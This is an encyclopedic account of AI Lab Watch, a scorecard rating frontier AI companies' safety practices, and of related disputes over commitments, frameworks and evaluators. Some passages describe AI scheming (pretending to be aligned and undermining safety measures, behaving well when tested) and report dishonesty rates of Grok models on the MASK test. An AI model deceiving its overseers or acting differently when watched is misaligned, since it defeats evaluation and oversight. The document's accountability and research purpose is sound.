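# AI Lab Watch: how Zach Stein-Perlman founded it and how it changed

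## Who started AI Lab Watch, and what it was meant to achieve

AI Lab Watch is a website about the safety practices of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher, launched it on 30 April 2024 and maintained it, largely by himself, until September 2025. He listed steps AI companies could take to make their systems safer, recorded what each company did, and gave each company percentage scores. On the site's home page in July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he worried about powerful future AI systems causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His table then covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek.

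People in the field call most of these businesses frontier AI companies, or simply labs. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, used "frontier AI" for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the group changes as the technology improves. Much of what Stein-Perlman tracked concerns how these companies deal with models that could become dangerous. A dangerous-capability evaluation, or eval, tests whether a model could substantially help somebody cause serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future safety practice that no law requires. The main penalty for breaking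 one is that people notice, which depends on somebody keeping track of whether companies do what they promised.

### Earlier work

Stein-Perlman came to the subject through AI Impacts, a small organisation that researches how AI may develop and what risks it may bring. Its review of 2022 lists him as one of three research analysts hired as it grew from two full-time staff to seven (Stewart and Grace, 2022). He first studied what people believed about AI, working with Katja Grace, the lead researcher, on a survey of 738 machine-learning experts about progress in the field, and reviewing opinion polls of the American public.

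In 2023 he turned to the companies. Stein-Perlman put a reading list of policy ideas on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on 17 April, and a reading list of ideas for AI labs a week later. In May he shared *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), for which researchers had asked 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. Fifty-one replied. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

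His other collection that year, *AI labs' statements on governance* (2023), gathered quotations from three labs and their leaders on regulation and standards. He posted it on 4 July, and AI Impacts (2023) published a version on its wiki the same day. The quotations included OpenAI's view that individual companies should be "held to an extremely high standard of acting responsibly", and Senate testimony by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he would require independent audits of whether a model met stated safety thresholds. Such quotations are useful to critics because a company that has asked for high standards cannot easily object to being held to them.

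By then he was already thinking about grading labs. In its April to June newsletter, AI Impacts (2023) listed a project of his on ways to evaluate the safety of labs' practices. In the July to October issue, AI Impacts (2023) described his current project as one on best practices for frontier labs. If this was the same project, the new description makes sense, because grading a company requires first deciding what it ought to do, and in 2023 that was far from settled.

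### The October 2023 review

That autumn, ahead of its AI Safety Summit, the British government offered a standard of sorts. The technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and six did so on 27 October. A government press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described the aims as transparency and sharing best practice. The same day, the government issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which lists 42 recommended practices in nine categories.

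Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and seven co-authors, including Stein-Perlman, compared the companies' policies with the government's list in a rapid review. Fifteen researchers, including the nine authors, scored the policies. A policy earned two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it may have met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score, and the team converted the totals into percentages and letter grades.

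| Company | Score | Grade | Main reason for lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | B | Gave no detail on how it collects and audits training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | C | Was still preparing its safety framework |
| Microsoft | 75% | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished framework |
| OpenAI | 74% | C | Had not published its safety framework |
| Amazon | 58% | E | Left out risk management and made no commitment to outside audits |
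| Meta | 48% | F | Weak on securing model weights and preventing misuse |

(A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Meta favoured releasing them openly, which rules out many of the safeguards on the government's list.)

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that no company was meeting more than 82% of best practices, but the percentages are easy to misread because a "maybe" earned half marks. Anthropic's 82%, about 69 points, could mean as few as 27 practices clearly met and 15 doubtful ones. The team also scored what companies had written rather than what they did. Misreading a question about training data as one about user data seems to account for most of the points Anthropic lost. The reviewers treated the officials' list as best practice throughout, although the officials had called it "emerging processes" and said that practice was still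 evolving.

All six companies met the recommendation to conduct research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that its wording was too vague. None met either the recommendation to invite outsiders to assess their training data or the one to prepare for worst-case misuse, for example by quickly withdrawing a model. The reviewers published their spreadsheet so that readers could try other scores. They hoped that comparing companies would encourage them to make commitments and be more transparent, starting a "race to the top", but they also concluded that regulation was needed.

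### The launch

Six months later Stein-Perlman published a comparison that used his own list of practices, with himself as the only judge. He announced it on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and still in beta. Michael Keenan had done most of the web development. Ben West commented that people had discussed such a site for a while but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making it.

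The post reads partly as an announcement and partly as a request for help. Stein-Perlman thought the site was the best existing resource for several kinds of question. He asked readers for better criteria, collaborators, an institution to house the project, and a job offer. He promised to keep the site up to date in any case, but whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it would depend on the feedback.

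The companies gave Stein-Perlman very little information. In *Questions for labs*, posted the day after the launch, Stein-Perlman (2024) reported that he had sent some of them questions a week earlier and had failed to reach Microsoft. One person answered, in a personal capacity and in a very limited way, so he had to work almost entirely from what the companies chose to publish. When a commenter on the post suggested further questions about the companies' dealings with governments, he replied that he was not sure what the theory of change was for listing them, that is, how listing them was supposed to lead to a desired result. Readers soon asked him for the site's own theory of change.

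### Accountability and public attention

A public comparison might change a company in the following way. Someone decides what a responsible company would do, finds out which companies do it, and publishes the results side by side. A company at the bottom can then no longer claim that nobody in the industry does better. The table is seen by people whose opinion matters to the company, such as customers, job applicants, staff, journalists and legislators. Some of them complain or go elsewhere, and managers conclude that adopting the missing practice is easier than explaining its absence. Stein-Perlman could make the comparison himself, but the later steps depend on readers whom the company has some reason to care about.

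Two days after the launch, a commenter called ixex wrote under the EA Forum post that they had assumed the site was meant to put pressure on the labs, which would require some public attention. ixex asked whether it was instead meant to help AI safety people monitor the labs. Stein-Perlman replied that the original goal had involved getting attention, but that he had realised weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He said he had launched without a sharp goal, largely to get feedback on whether to continue and what the goals should be.

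Some readers thought he was giving up too early. Yanni Kyriacos proposed keeping the detailed site and adding a version that people could share as a meme, as the Australian group Alliance for Animals does before elections. Stein-Perlman replied that a version built for attention would need more than simplicity. Its criteria would have to be better justified, more widely agreeable and less focused on existential risk. A credible organisation would have to run or at least endorse it, and recognised experts would have to do the scoring, ideally by a set process. He thought this would take a lot of resources and expected someone else to fill the niche soon. He wrote that his own version would still have little public attention even if it got a thousand times more.

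ixex thought that attention was probably within reach if he found an institutional home, and that improving an existing project was better than waiting for another. Kyriacos asked whether the expected project was inside information or wishful thinking, and got no answer. Another commenter, DrGunn, noted that the organisation SaferAI was supposed to have launched a ratings site that April and had made nothing public so far.

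Stein-Perlman's prediction turned out to be right. By December 2025, *Fortune* was covering the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). But his reasoning had a weak point. He had built the site because of existential risk, and by his own account a popular version would put less weight on it. A better-placed rival could take over the job of embarrassing companies without pressing them on the things he cared about most.

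He may also have overestimated how much attention the site needed. The AI Impacts newsletter that described his work on best practices also summarised a case study by his colleague Harlan Stewart on Green Seal and SCS, the first eco-labelling programmes in the United States. They failed to transform the consumer market as they had intended, but they established themselves as experts at the right time and may thereby have influenced what institutions bought. If ratings of AI companies work in a similar way, a few well-informed readers could matter more than a large public, provided that they include people whom the companies want to hire or cannot easily ignore. This analogy rests on one cautious case study, and an AI company has no close equivalent of an institutional purchasing department. Still, it suggests that ixex's alternative, a site for specialists, was a more serious purpose than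 it sounded.

### The requests to Anthropic

*Akash's Shortform* listed Stein-Perlman among people who had openly criticised labs despite having little to gain from it. A reply said that noticing the good things labs do is often helpful too.

Stein-Perlman distinguished between holding companies accountable and helping them improve. Later in 2024, he published a list of requests under the heading *Asks for Anthropic* in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, his page of brief posts on LessWrong. He wrote that the list had started out as more a part of his "help labs improve project" than of his "hold labs accountable crusade". He chose Anthropic because he thought it was the best frontier lab on safety and the most likely to listen to him, whereas a critic who wanted accountability would begin with the worst performers. He said that a list for any other lab would include most of the same requests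 and many more. Two weeks before publishing the Anthropic list, he had sent nearly all of it privately to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee.

Some of the requests were large. He wanted Anthropic to give outside auditors good access to its models before release and let them publish their findings, and to stop advocating against good policy, a point he admitted was murky. Others would have required little more than a decision to publish. Anthropic took credit for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's directors, and he asked to see the agreement that governs it. He also asked the company to encourage staff to discuss their views on AI risk with outsiders, and reminded it that it had committed over a year earlier to a bug bounty programme, which pays people who report flaws, but had not set one up. He later marked the bug bounty item as done, though there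 is no evidence that his list contributed.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that he did feel free to speak, but that avoiding misleading statements while keeping confidences took far more effort than outsiders might think. He said he routinely ran even forum comments past several colleagues. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could reveal nothing they had learned from LessWrong. He guessed that many of his colleagues stayed quiet because this was exhausting and because a loud minority treated any slip as a lie.

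He also thought many of the requests could not be carried out. There were no established auditors or audit standards for AI safety yet. It was unclear how a company should choose if dozens of organisations applied, or what should happen if an auditor had quite different ideas about acceptable risk. He saw little use in simply asking for more of something, since Anthropic had generally considered this and judged the current amount to be the best available trade-off.

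These are real difficulties, and the auditing questions in particular needed answers. But Stein-Perlman had named three candidates: METR, an independent evaluator, and the British and American AI safety institutes. Anthropic had already given the British institute some access before releasing its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The claim about trade-offs is harder to assess, because outsiders cannot check a judgement when the reasons for it are confidential. A commenter called aysja had several times criticised Anthropic and been told that things looked better behind the scenes. Ben Pace, another commenter, suspected that the company's leaders had made the confidentiality rules so strict partly to make public debate hard for staff. Hatfield-Dodds rejected that, saying he was confident that everyone who set the rules saw this difficulty as a drawback. He called confidentiality by default "the only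 viable policy".

The thread moved on to whether Anthropic had any real plan for building powerful AI safely. Stein-Perlman, who had started it with a list of criticisms, ended up partly defending the company, arguing that if Anthropic did not build such systems, someone less careful would. He then wrote that the replies tended to make him sad and distracted, for which he blamed only himself, and asked people to stop commenting. Two and a half days after posting the list, he added a note at the top saying that he thought the list was fine but that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". By then Hatfield-Dodds had passed the document to some colleagues at Anthropic, which he could have done with just the private copy.

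## How the scorecard worked, and how it was rebuilt in 2025

For the first scorecard, Stein-Perlman turned each step he recommended to companies into a criterion and looked for public evidence on whether each company met it. He told one reader that criteria should ideally be objective and leave little to judgement calls that nobody else can follow. Each company earned points on each criterion, which were converted into a percentage for each category. Its overall score was a weighted average of those percentages.

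The 2024 categories included risk assessment, training, deployment, security, internal governance and the company's alignment programme, meaning its work on getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Another category, scalable alignment, covered methods that should keep working as models become more capable. The companies scored included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

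In the internal governance category, for example, about 30% of the points were for whistleblower policies, according to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and comments on both forums as Dan H. Another 20% seemed to be for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former staff from criticising the company. A company that did both and nothing else would have scored about 50% for internal governance. If the category had counted for a tenth of the total (an invented figure), those two policies would have added about five points to the overall score.

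Deciding whether a company had met a criterion could be harder than calculating its score. A commenter, Larks, had read that only Google DeepMind had given the British AI safety institute access to a model before release, and suggested tracking such access. Stein-Perlman replied that he already had a criterion for letting outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities. But he thought DeepMind deserved little credit, because it had apparently shared only a version with safety training and filters. Testing that version shows whether the filters work, but reveals much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them.

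Another reader wanted to change the weights, for instance to make scalable alignment count for more. Stein-Perlman made a spreadsheet for this and found that some overall scores were a point higher in it than on the site, probably because the site rounded down.

OpenAI and Anthropic did best in 2024. A commenter called Linch was unsure how much to conclude from this, because the two companies' position in the industry seemed to him really bad for safety, even if they were doing reasonable things. Google DeepMind's employees, by contrast, hold shares in its parent company Alphabet, so most of the variation in their earnings would not come from AI, at least in the short term. Stein-Perlman's criteria covered what companies did and promised, so the score of a company with bad incentives would fall only after it stopped behaving well.

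### Hendrycks's objections

Hendrycks posted a long list of complaints on LessWrong. The site's stated focus was extreme risks, but he thought the points were mostly about rogue AI, or systems that escape human control. For example, the risk assessment criteria seemed to him to prioritize models that scheme against their developers over biological threats. He wanted the site to admit this at the start rather than present itself as a comprehensive safety tracker. He also thought the criteria were odd even for someone mainly worried about rogue AI. Such a person might expect half the danger to come during training, because a model could escape then, and should give that period about half the priority.

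He had a more technical complaint about what he called triple counting. In the training category, having someone work on scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) earned twice as many points as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. A company that worked on scalable oversight would probably also score well on scalable alignment and on its alignment programme. One research team could therefore raise scores in three categories, which gave it more influence on the total than any single category's weight suggested. The company did not even have to use the resulting techniques on the models it released.

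The site also left unclear what it counted as alignment research. According to the site, other labs near the frontier published basically none. Hendrycks pointed out that Meta had published dozens of papers labeled alignment research, some of them not very different from work on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles. He regarded such research as general capabilities work, but he thought that Stein-Perlman needed to explain how he drew the line and that it could not depend on whether the researchers belonged to the effective altruism movement.

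Hendrycks thought companies got too many points for voluntary commitments, which are easy to break. But he wanted OpenAI to get more credit for promising 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. He called this a huge commitment. Stein-Perlman answered that the promise covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, for use over four years. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 supply would be only 1.25% of its supply in 2027. Hendrycks replied that he had heard OpenAI staff outside the team complain that it had too much computing power. He may have been right about how much the team had in 2024, but Stein-Perlman read the promise correctly. After OpenAI disbanded the team, a reader asked whether the company's alignment programme score should now be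 zero.

Hendrycks was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% on risk assessment. The company had signed the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023, and he believed all the signatories were checking for the relevant hazards. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as evidence, since a signature shows that a company promised to run tests but not which tests it ran or what it found.

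Stein-Perlman found security harder to score. Hendrycks thought the scores might be backwards, because large technology companies have spent years protecting valuable systems and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic have not. He said Google reliably did basic things like using YubiKeys, physical keys that staff need to log in, while other places did not. Stein-Perlman also had the impression that Google's security was better, but he said it was hard to capture this with objective criteria using public information. He said he had put disclaimers about it in four to six places and was extremely interested in suggestions. Hendrycks was not sure what a good checklist would look like either. Disclaimers do not fix the overall score, though, because it is a weighted average, and someone comparing two overall scores cannot see how much of the difference comes from a doubtful security score.

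Hendrycks also wanted the scorecard to give points for how companies respond to legislation. His centre had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, and had found some companies much more antagonistic than others. He suspected that this separated good companies from bad ones better than most of the existing criteria did. Stein-Perlman said he would link to a good write-up of companies' policy advocacy if one existed, and might defer to it. When a reader of his questions for labs raised the same subject, he replied that it was sometimes fine for a lab to say somewhat different things about policy in public and in private. If so, public statements are a poor basis for scoring a company's lobbying. Hendrycks had seen some of the private behaviour, but Stein-Perlman would have had to rely on his account of it.

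Overall, Hendrycks found the scorecard "a little too quirky and not ecumenical enough" to generate social pressure. Stein-Perlman thanked him, said he disagreed on some facts, and offered to write a detailed defence if readers thought the comment showed that the project was full of mistakes.

### Customer checks and open weights

Hendrycks had also noticed that the deployment category seemed to penalise companies for releasing model weights openly. Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback before the launch, at first disagreed with Hendrycks but agreed after looking again. The category began by allowing some open releases, since a company could either keep its most powerful models private or name a risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. But the criteria that followed called for specific safeguards that are impossible with open release.

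One of these safeguards was KYC ("know your customer"), the term banks use for checking who their clients are. An AI company that runs its models on its own servers can ask for identification before giving someone access and can cut off a customer who tries to misuse the models, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

If a company keeps its weights private and its model is too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, checking customers would cost money and annoy people for little benefit. A sensible company might build the system, decide what level of capability would make the checks worthwhile, and wait. Under the 2024 criterion it would get no points, while a company that already checked everybody would get them. The commenter thought that a credible plan to use safeguards when models became powerful should be enough, and that with such a plan, even openly releasing a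 model like Meta's Llama 3 70B would probably be good.

Stein-Perlman agreed that this was a flaw. He wrote that, technically, the criterion should require a lab either to use KYC or to show that it was prepared to introduce it at some capability or risk threshold that was not too high. He had not spelled this out because he thought it would not change any lab's score. He also conceded that the site contradicted the principle in places, for example by stating that certain criteria required private weights.

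The revised criterion would also have a problem, because companies might earn points just by announcing plans. The commenter recognized this too, and insisted that security should be an exception. He could not think of a fully convincing way for a company to prove that it would be able to protect its weights later. A server that had withstood well-funded professional attackers would be decent evidence that the company could do part of what was needed. Stein-Perlman noted that even a company able to introduce other safeguards might find it difficult to demonstrate this, and that the deployment criteria mostly did not work well for companies behind the frontier.

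He raised an even stranger case himself. A perfectly responsible lab might release a risky model because it thought frightening people would do more good than the release did harm, and perhaps it should get full marks. He pointed out that covering every such case would make the criteria harder to read. The commenter suspected that any scorecard of this kind would have somewhat arbitrary requirements, which seems right. Outsiders can only check what is visible, such as whether a company verifies its customers, and whether that is worth doing depends on the model.

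A reader who had discussed the project with Stein-Perlman liked the scorecard for a different reason. It showed concrete differences between Anthropic and OpenAI. He said people worried about existential risk were often accused of favouring Anthropic because they had friends there, and many understood only superficially how the two companies differed. But he hoped nobody would confuse relative with absolute responsibility, since a company could rank first and still cause a catastrophe, and the site took no position on whether anyone should be trying to build AGI.

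### The 2025 version

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced on 26 May 2025 that he had redone the content from scratch. Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, designed the new pages. Readers could see details by clicking a row for a category, a column for a company or a cell for a single score. In his AI Lab Watch newsletter post *I made a new safety scorecard*, he also pointed readers to a chat button for feedback and to a second site he was building about companies' tests for dangerous capabilities.

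The table below shows the scores on AI Lab Watch on 13 July 2025, as percentages. The last row shows what the totals would be if every category counted equally, and does not come from the site.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
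| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk information sharing | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Equal weights** | | 25.6 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

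The new categories addressed some of the old complaints. The misuse prevention category covered only models that a company hosts on its own servers and offers to customers through an API, which lets other software connect to them. Companies were expected to prepare safeguards for when models could enable catastrophic harm, which is close to what the commenter on customer checks had wanted. The category for boosting safety research specified work on extreme risks, and companies could also earn points by publishing that work, mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models. Meta scored 28% in this category, which provided 3.9 of its 4.6 points overall.

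The 2025 scorecard dropped the categories for training and internal governance. The security category now covered whether companies, in anticipation of AI that massively speeds up research, were preparing to protect their weights and code from even the most capable state hackers. The risk information sharing category resembled a reader's 2024 suggestion for a row on transparency, although the reader had also wanted information about whistleblowing and safety culture. There was still no category for lobbying, and Microsoft still scored 1% for risk assessment.

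Stein-Perlman moved further from Hendrycks on rogue AI. He gave 21% of the weight to scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned and undermines safety measures to gain power, and only 12% to preventing misuse. Scheming now had its own row, which made the emphasis easy to see.

To get a company's overall score, multiply each category score by its weight and add the results. For Anthropic in July:

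(44 × 0.27) + (3 × 0.21) + (68 × 0.14) + (12 × 0.12) + (3 × 0.12) + (35 × 0.08) + (14 × 0.06) = 27.5

The site showed 27. By September 2025, when Stein-Perlman stopped updating it, Anthropic scored 4% on scheming, 70% on safety research and 14% on misuse. The same sum then gives 28.2, and more than three quarters of that comes from risk assessment and safety research.

The weights were largely Stein-Perlman's judgement. With equal weights, the top three companies keep their order, but Meta loses its lead over xAI and the two tie at 4.4%. A harsher test swaps the largest and smallest weights, so that planning counts for 27% and risk assessment for 6%, and Anthropic still leads DeepMind by 21.2% to 20.4%. Anthropic's first place therefore didn't depend much on the weights, but different criteria could have changed it, and DeepMind was ahead on scheming, security and planning. The order further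 down meant very little, and most of xAI's score came from risk information sharing alone.

These scores are historical. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which uses a different method, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI led on risk assessment.

### What a percentage meant

Stein-Perlman announced the new scorecard with the remark that he did not feel great about the numbers and mostly saw it as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had answered his requests the year before, asked why there were so many numbers on the site in that case. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent while preserving their value. (Seeing the two names together was a surprise to Caleb Biddulph, who had believed until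 then that Zac and Zach were one person. He had thus been reading a scorecard with Anthropic at the top under the impression that an Anthropic employee ran it.)

A commenter called habryka, who had done some of the design, defended the numbers as a guide to what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. Readers could start with the rows where companies differed widely, or where scores were unusually high or low. In the July table, those rows would include safety research, where scores ran from 0 to 68%, and scheming, where no company scored more than 8%.

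Anders Lindström liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. It was a fair question, but no one in the thread answered it. OpenAI's 37% for boosting safety research meant it had earned 37% of the points Stein-Perlman had assigned to his criteria in that category. The score doesn't measure the probability of a disaster, and a company with twice the score is not necessarily twice as safe.

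The same company can get very different percentages from different lists of criteria. Anthropic earned 82% in the October 2023 review, but in Stein-Perlman's own 2025 table, a company that matched the best score in every category would have had only 29%. Much of his list concerned preparation for future dangers. Scheming, misuse and extreme security made up 45% of the weight, and no company got more than 12% in any of them. Using more criteria does not remove this problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which cites AI Lab Watch, covers twelve developers with 65 weighted criteria and gives reasons for each score, so a reader can dispute every step, but its results still depend on which criteria and weights were chosen.

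Stein-Perlman told visitors to AI Lab Watch that his criteria were not exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure. He said he had weighted the criteria he did use by their current importance for safety and by how informative they were. "I endorse the words more than the numbers," he wrote, though the front page showed the numbers and readers had to click through for most of the explanation.

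## The record of company promises and conduct

Stein-Perlman published a lot of his writing outside the scorecard, on reference pages and in a blog. The pages collected companies' promises, their lobbying, and occasions when they seemed to have misled people or broken their word. He posted the blog on LessWrong and sent it out as a free Substack newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 20 issues of *AI Lab Watch*, the last in September 2025, so he published a little more than one a month.

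### The commitments page

Stein-Perlman announced a page of companies' commitments on 31 May 2024 and called it the best of the site's reference pages. He asked readers to send him any promise he had missed that concerned AI safety and extreme risks or was otherwise notable. He did not count every statement about the future as a commitment. A company can usefully explain what it expects to do in a situation without promising to do it, and he wanted companies to distinguish such explanations from commitments.

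Stein-Perlman thought that when a company finds a good thing to do, it should generally announce it and show that it is doing it. This earns the company credit, makes it more likely to follow through, and may prompt rivals to do the same. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its models will be can promise specific responses to specific warning signs. If a measure would be costly and ineffective for one company alone, the company can promise to take it once assured that all the other frontier companies will too. He also listed promises that no company had made, such as to stop deploying a model that had demonstrably tried to escape.

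The page had no connection to the scorecard, although some of the scorecard's criteria gave points for promises. Stein-Perlman did not explain this in the announcement, but the reason may be his view, stated elsewhere, that a "wall of shame" for broken promises would discourage companies from making promises that outsiders could check. He wrote that a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that never makes any. Deducting points for each broken promise would therefore have favored companies that made no promises.

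Sometimes it was unclear whether a company had made a promise. Politico and the British government reported that companies had agreed to give the British AI safety institute access to their models before release. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), Stein-Perlman suspected that they had not, and that the reports stemmed from a session on safety testing at the 2023 summit, which produced no specific commitments. He did not understand why the companies had not clarified this.

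### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment pledge of July 2023, which Hendrycks and Stein-Perlman had argued about, was for "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for *Fortune* that nobody told the Superalignment team how to calculate this. One of his sources said the pledge could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

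OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten months into the four years. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, then at a steady rate the team should have received about 17 units before it was disbanded on the first reading, 4 on the second, and less than 2 on the third.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI set the team's computing budget every quarter, and they said managers routinely refused requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the problem had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

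Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later investigated Altman for *The New Yorker*. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of their article, the team got only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. If that is a share of what the company had at the time, the amount may be larger than it looks. If OpenAI's supply had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would be 4 units a year in the example above, close to the 5 that the second reading requires.

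These reports rule out the most generous reading of the pledge and make the second doubtful. They can't rule out the third, under which OpenAI owed most of the computing power at the end, but by then the team no longer existed. OpenAI could argue that it had promised the computing power for the research rather than for the team, and so count later alignment work by other staff. To check that, an outsider would need to know how much computing power the company had in July 2023 and how much it has since used for such work.

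In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had met them. OpenAI ranked first with 83%. The computing pledge was not among the eight commitments, so OpenAI's score did not depend on what happened to its Superalignment team.

### Safety frameworks

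Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, and Stein-Perlman criticised it the next day in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*. The framework defined seven dangerous levels of capability, such as a model being able to acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. DeepMind aimed to test for warning signs each time the effective computing power behind its models grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). If it found them, the company would "formulate a response plan".

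Stein-Perlman found the testing plans reasonable but objected that DeepMind did not say in advance which safeguards would follow from which results. He noted that DeepMind used the word "aim" a lot and never used "commit", and he thought it deserved little credit without commitments.

Someone replying from DeepMind's side thanked him for reading the document so closely and cleared up some ambiguities, which he added to the post. The respondent said the company preferred to try out the framework while the science was young, and was already running such tests without having formally committed to them. The respondent also welcomed how carefully Google's leaders chose which commitments to make. Wanting to make only promises it will keep is a respectable reason for a company to promise less, but it leaves outsiders with very little to hold the company to.

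In the same post, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's framework promising and OpenAI's unpromising. A commenter thought this unfair because Anthropic had not yet written its rules for the more dangerous models, while OpenAI had at least offered its best guess. Stein-Perlman accepted the commenter's less enthusiastic description of Anthropic's framework but still preferred it, partly because Anthropic applied the same rules to models it used internally, where he thought much of the risk might lie. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, was also less negative about OpenAI's framework, provided the company carried it out in spirit.

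Within days, companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write such frameworks. Stein-Perlman welcomed the promise in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024), but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve frameworks, including version 3.0 of DeepMind's.

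xAI, Elon Musk's company, published one of the twelve in August 2025. It promised to deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate was below 50% on a test called MASK. The test checks what a model believes by asking it directly, then pressures it to say something else and counts a contradiction as a lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

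In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the honesty test MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because a model with secret goals might behave well whenever it suspected a test. He also thought the limit on lying was far too high. Evasions and refusals do not count as lies, so a model can pass even if it is not honest very often. xAI's earlier model, Grok 2, had lied 63% of the time and been honest only 14% of the time.

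A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It explained that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule had no exception for weak models or coding models, though these may be sensible reasons not to worry. Anyone could check this commitment, unlike OpenAI's pledge, by comparing two documents that xAI had published. Because Stein-Perlman considered the limit nearly meaningless, the breach was better evidence of xAI's attitude to its own policy than of any danger from the model.

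When Stein-Perlman sent the post to his newsletter subscribers, he said xAI had not replied and he had heard no disagreement. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025) then credited AI Lab Watch with pointing out the violation. That week California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said the law would also require them to publish those policies and report the most serious safety incidents.

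In its next framework, xAI (2025) said it complied with the new law, and xAI (2026) replaced that version the following June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report in which the Future of Life Institute found that the largest companies had weakened important voluntary commitments. The institute gave xAI a failing grade.

### Outside testers

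Stein-Perlman wrote in his May 2024 post on external evaluators that METR did not regularly test companies' models before release, though many people in AI safety believed it did. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since.

He wanted evaluators to test models without the usual safety training and filters, because if experts can't get dangerous help from those versions, ordinary users probably can't get it from the released ones. He also warned against confusing such tests with external red teaming, which the companies had promised the White House. A red teamer, such as a biologist, might spend about ten hours trying to get dangerous output from a model, whereas an evaluation team uses a set of standardised tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop.

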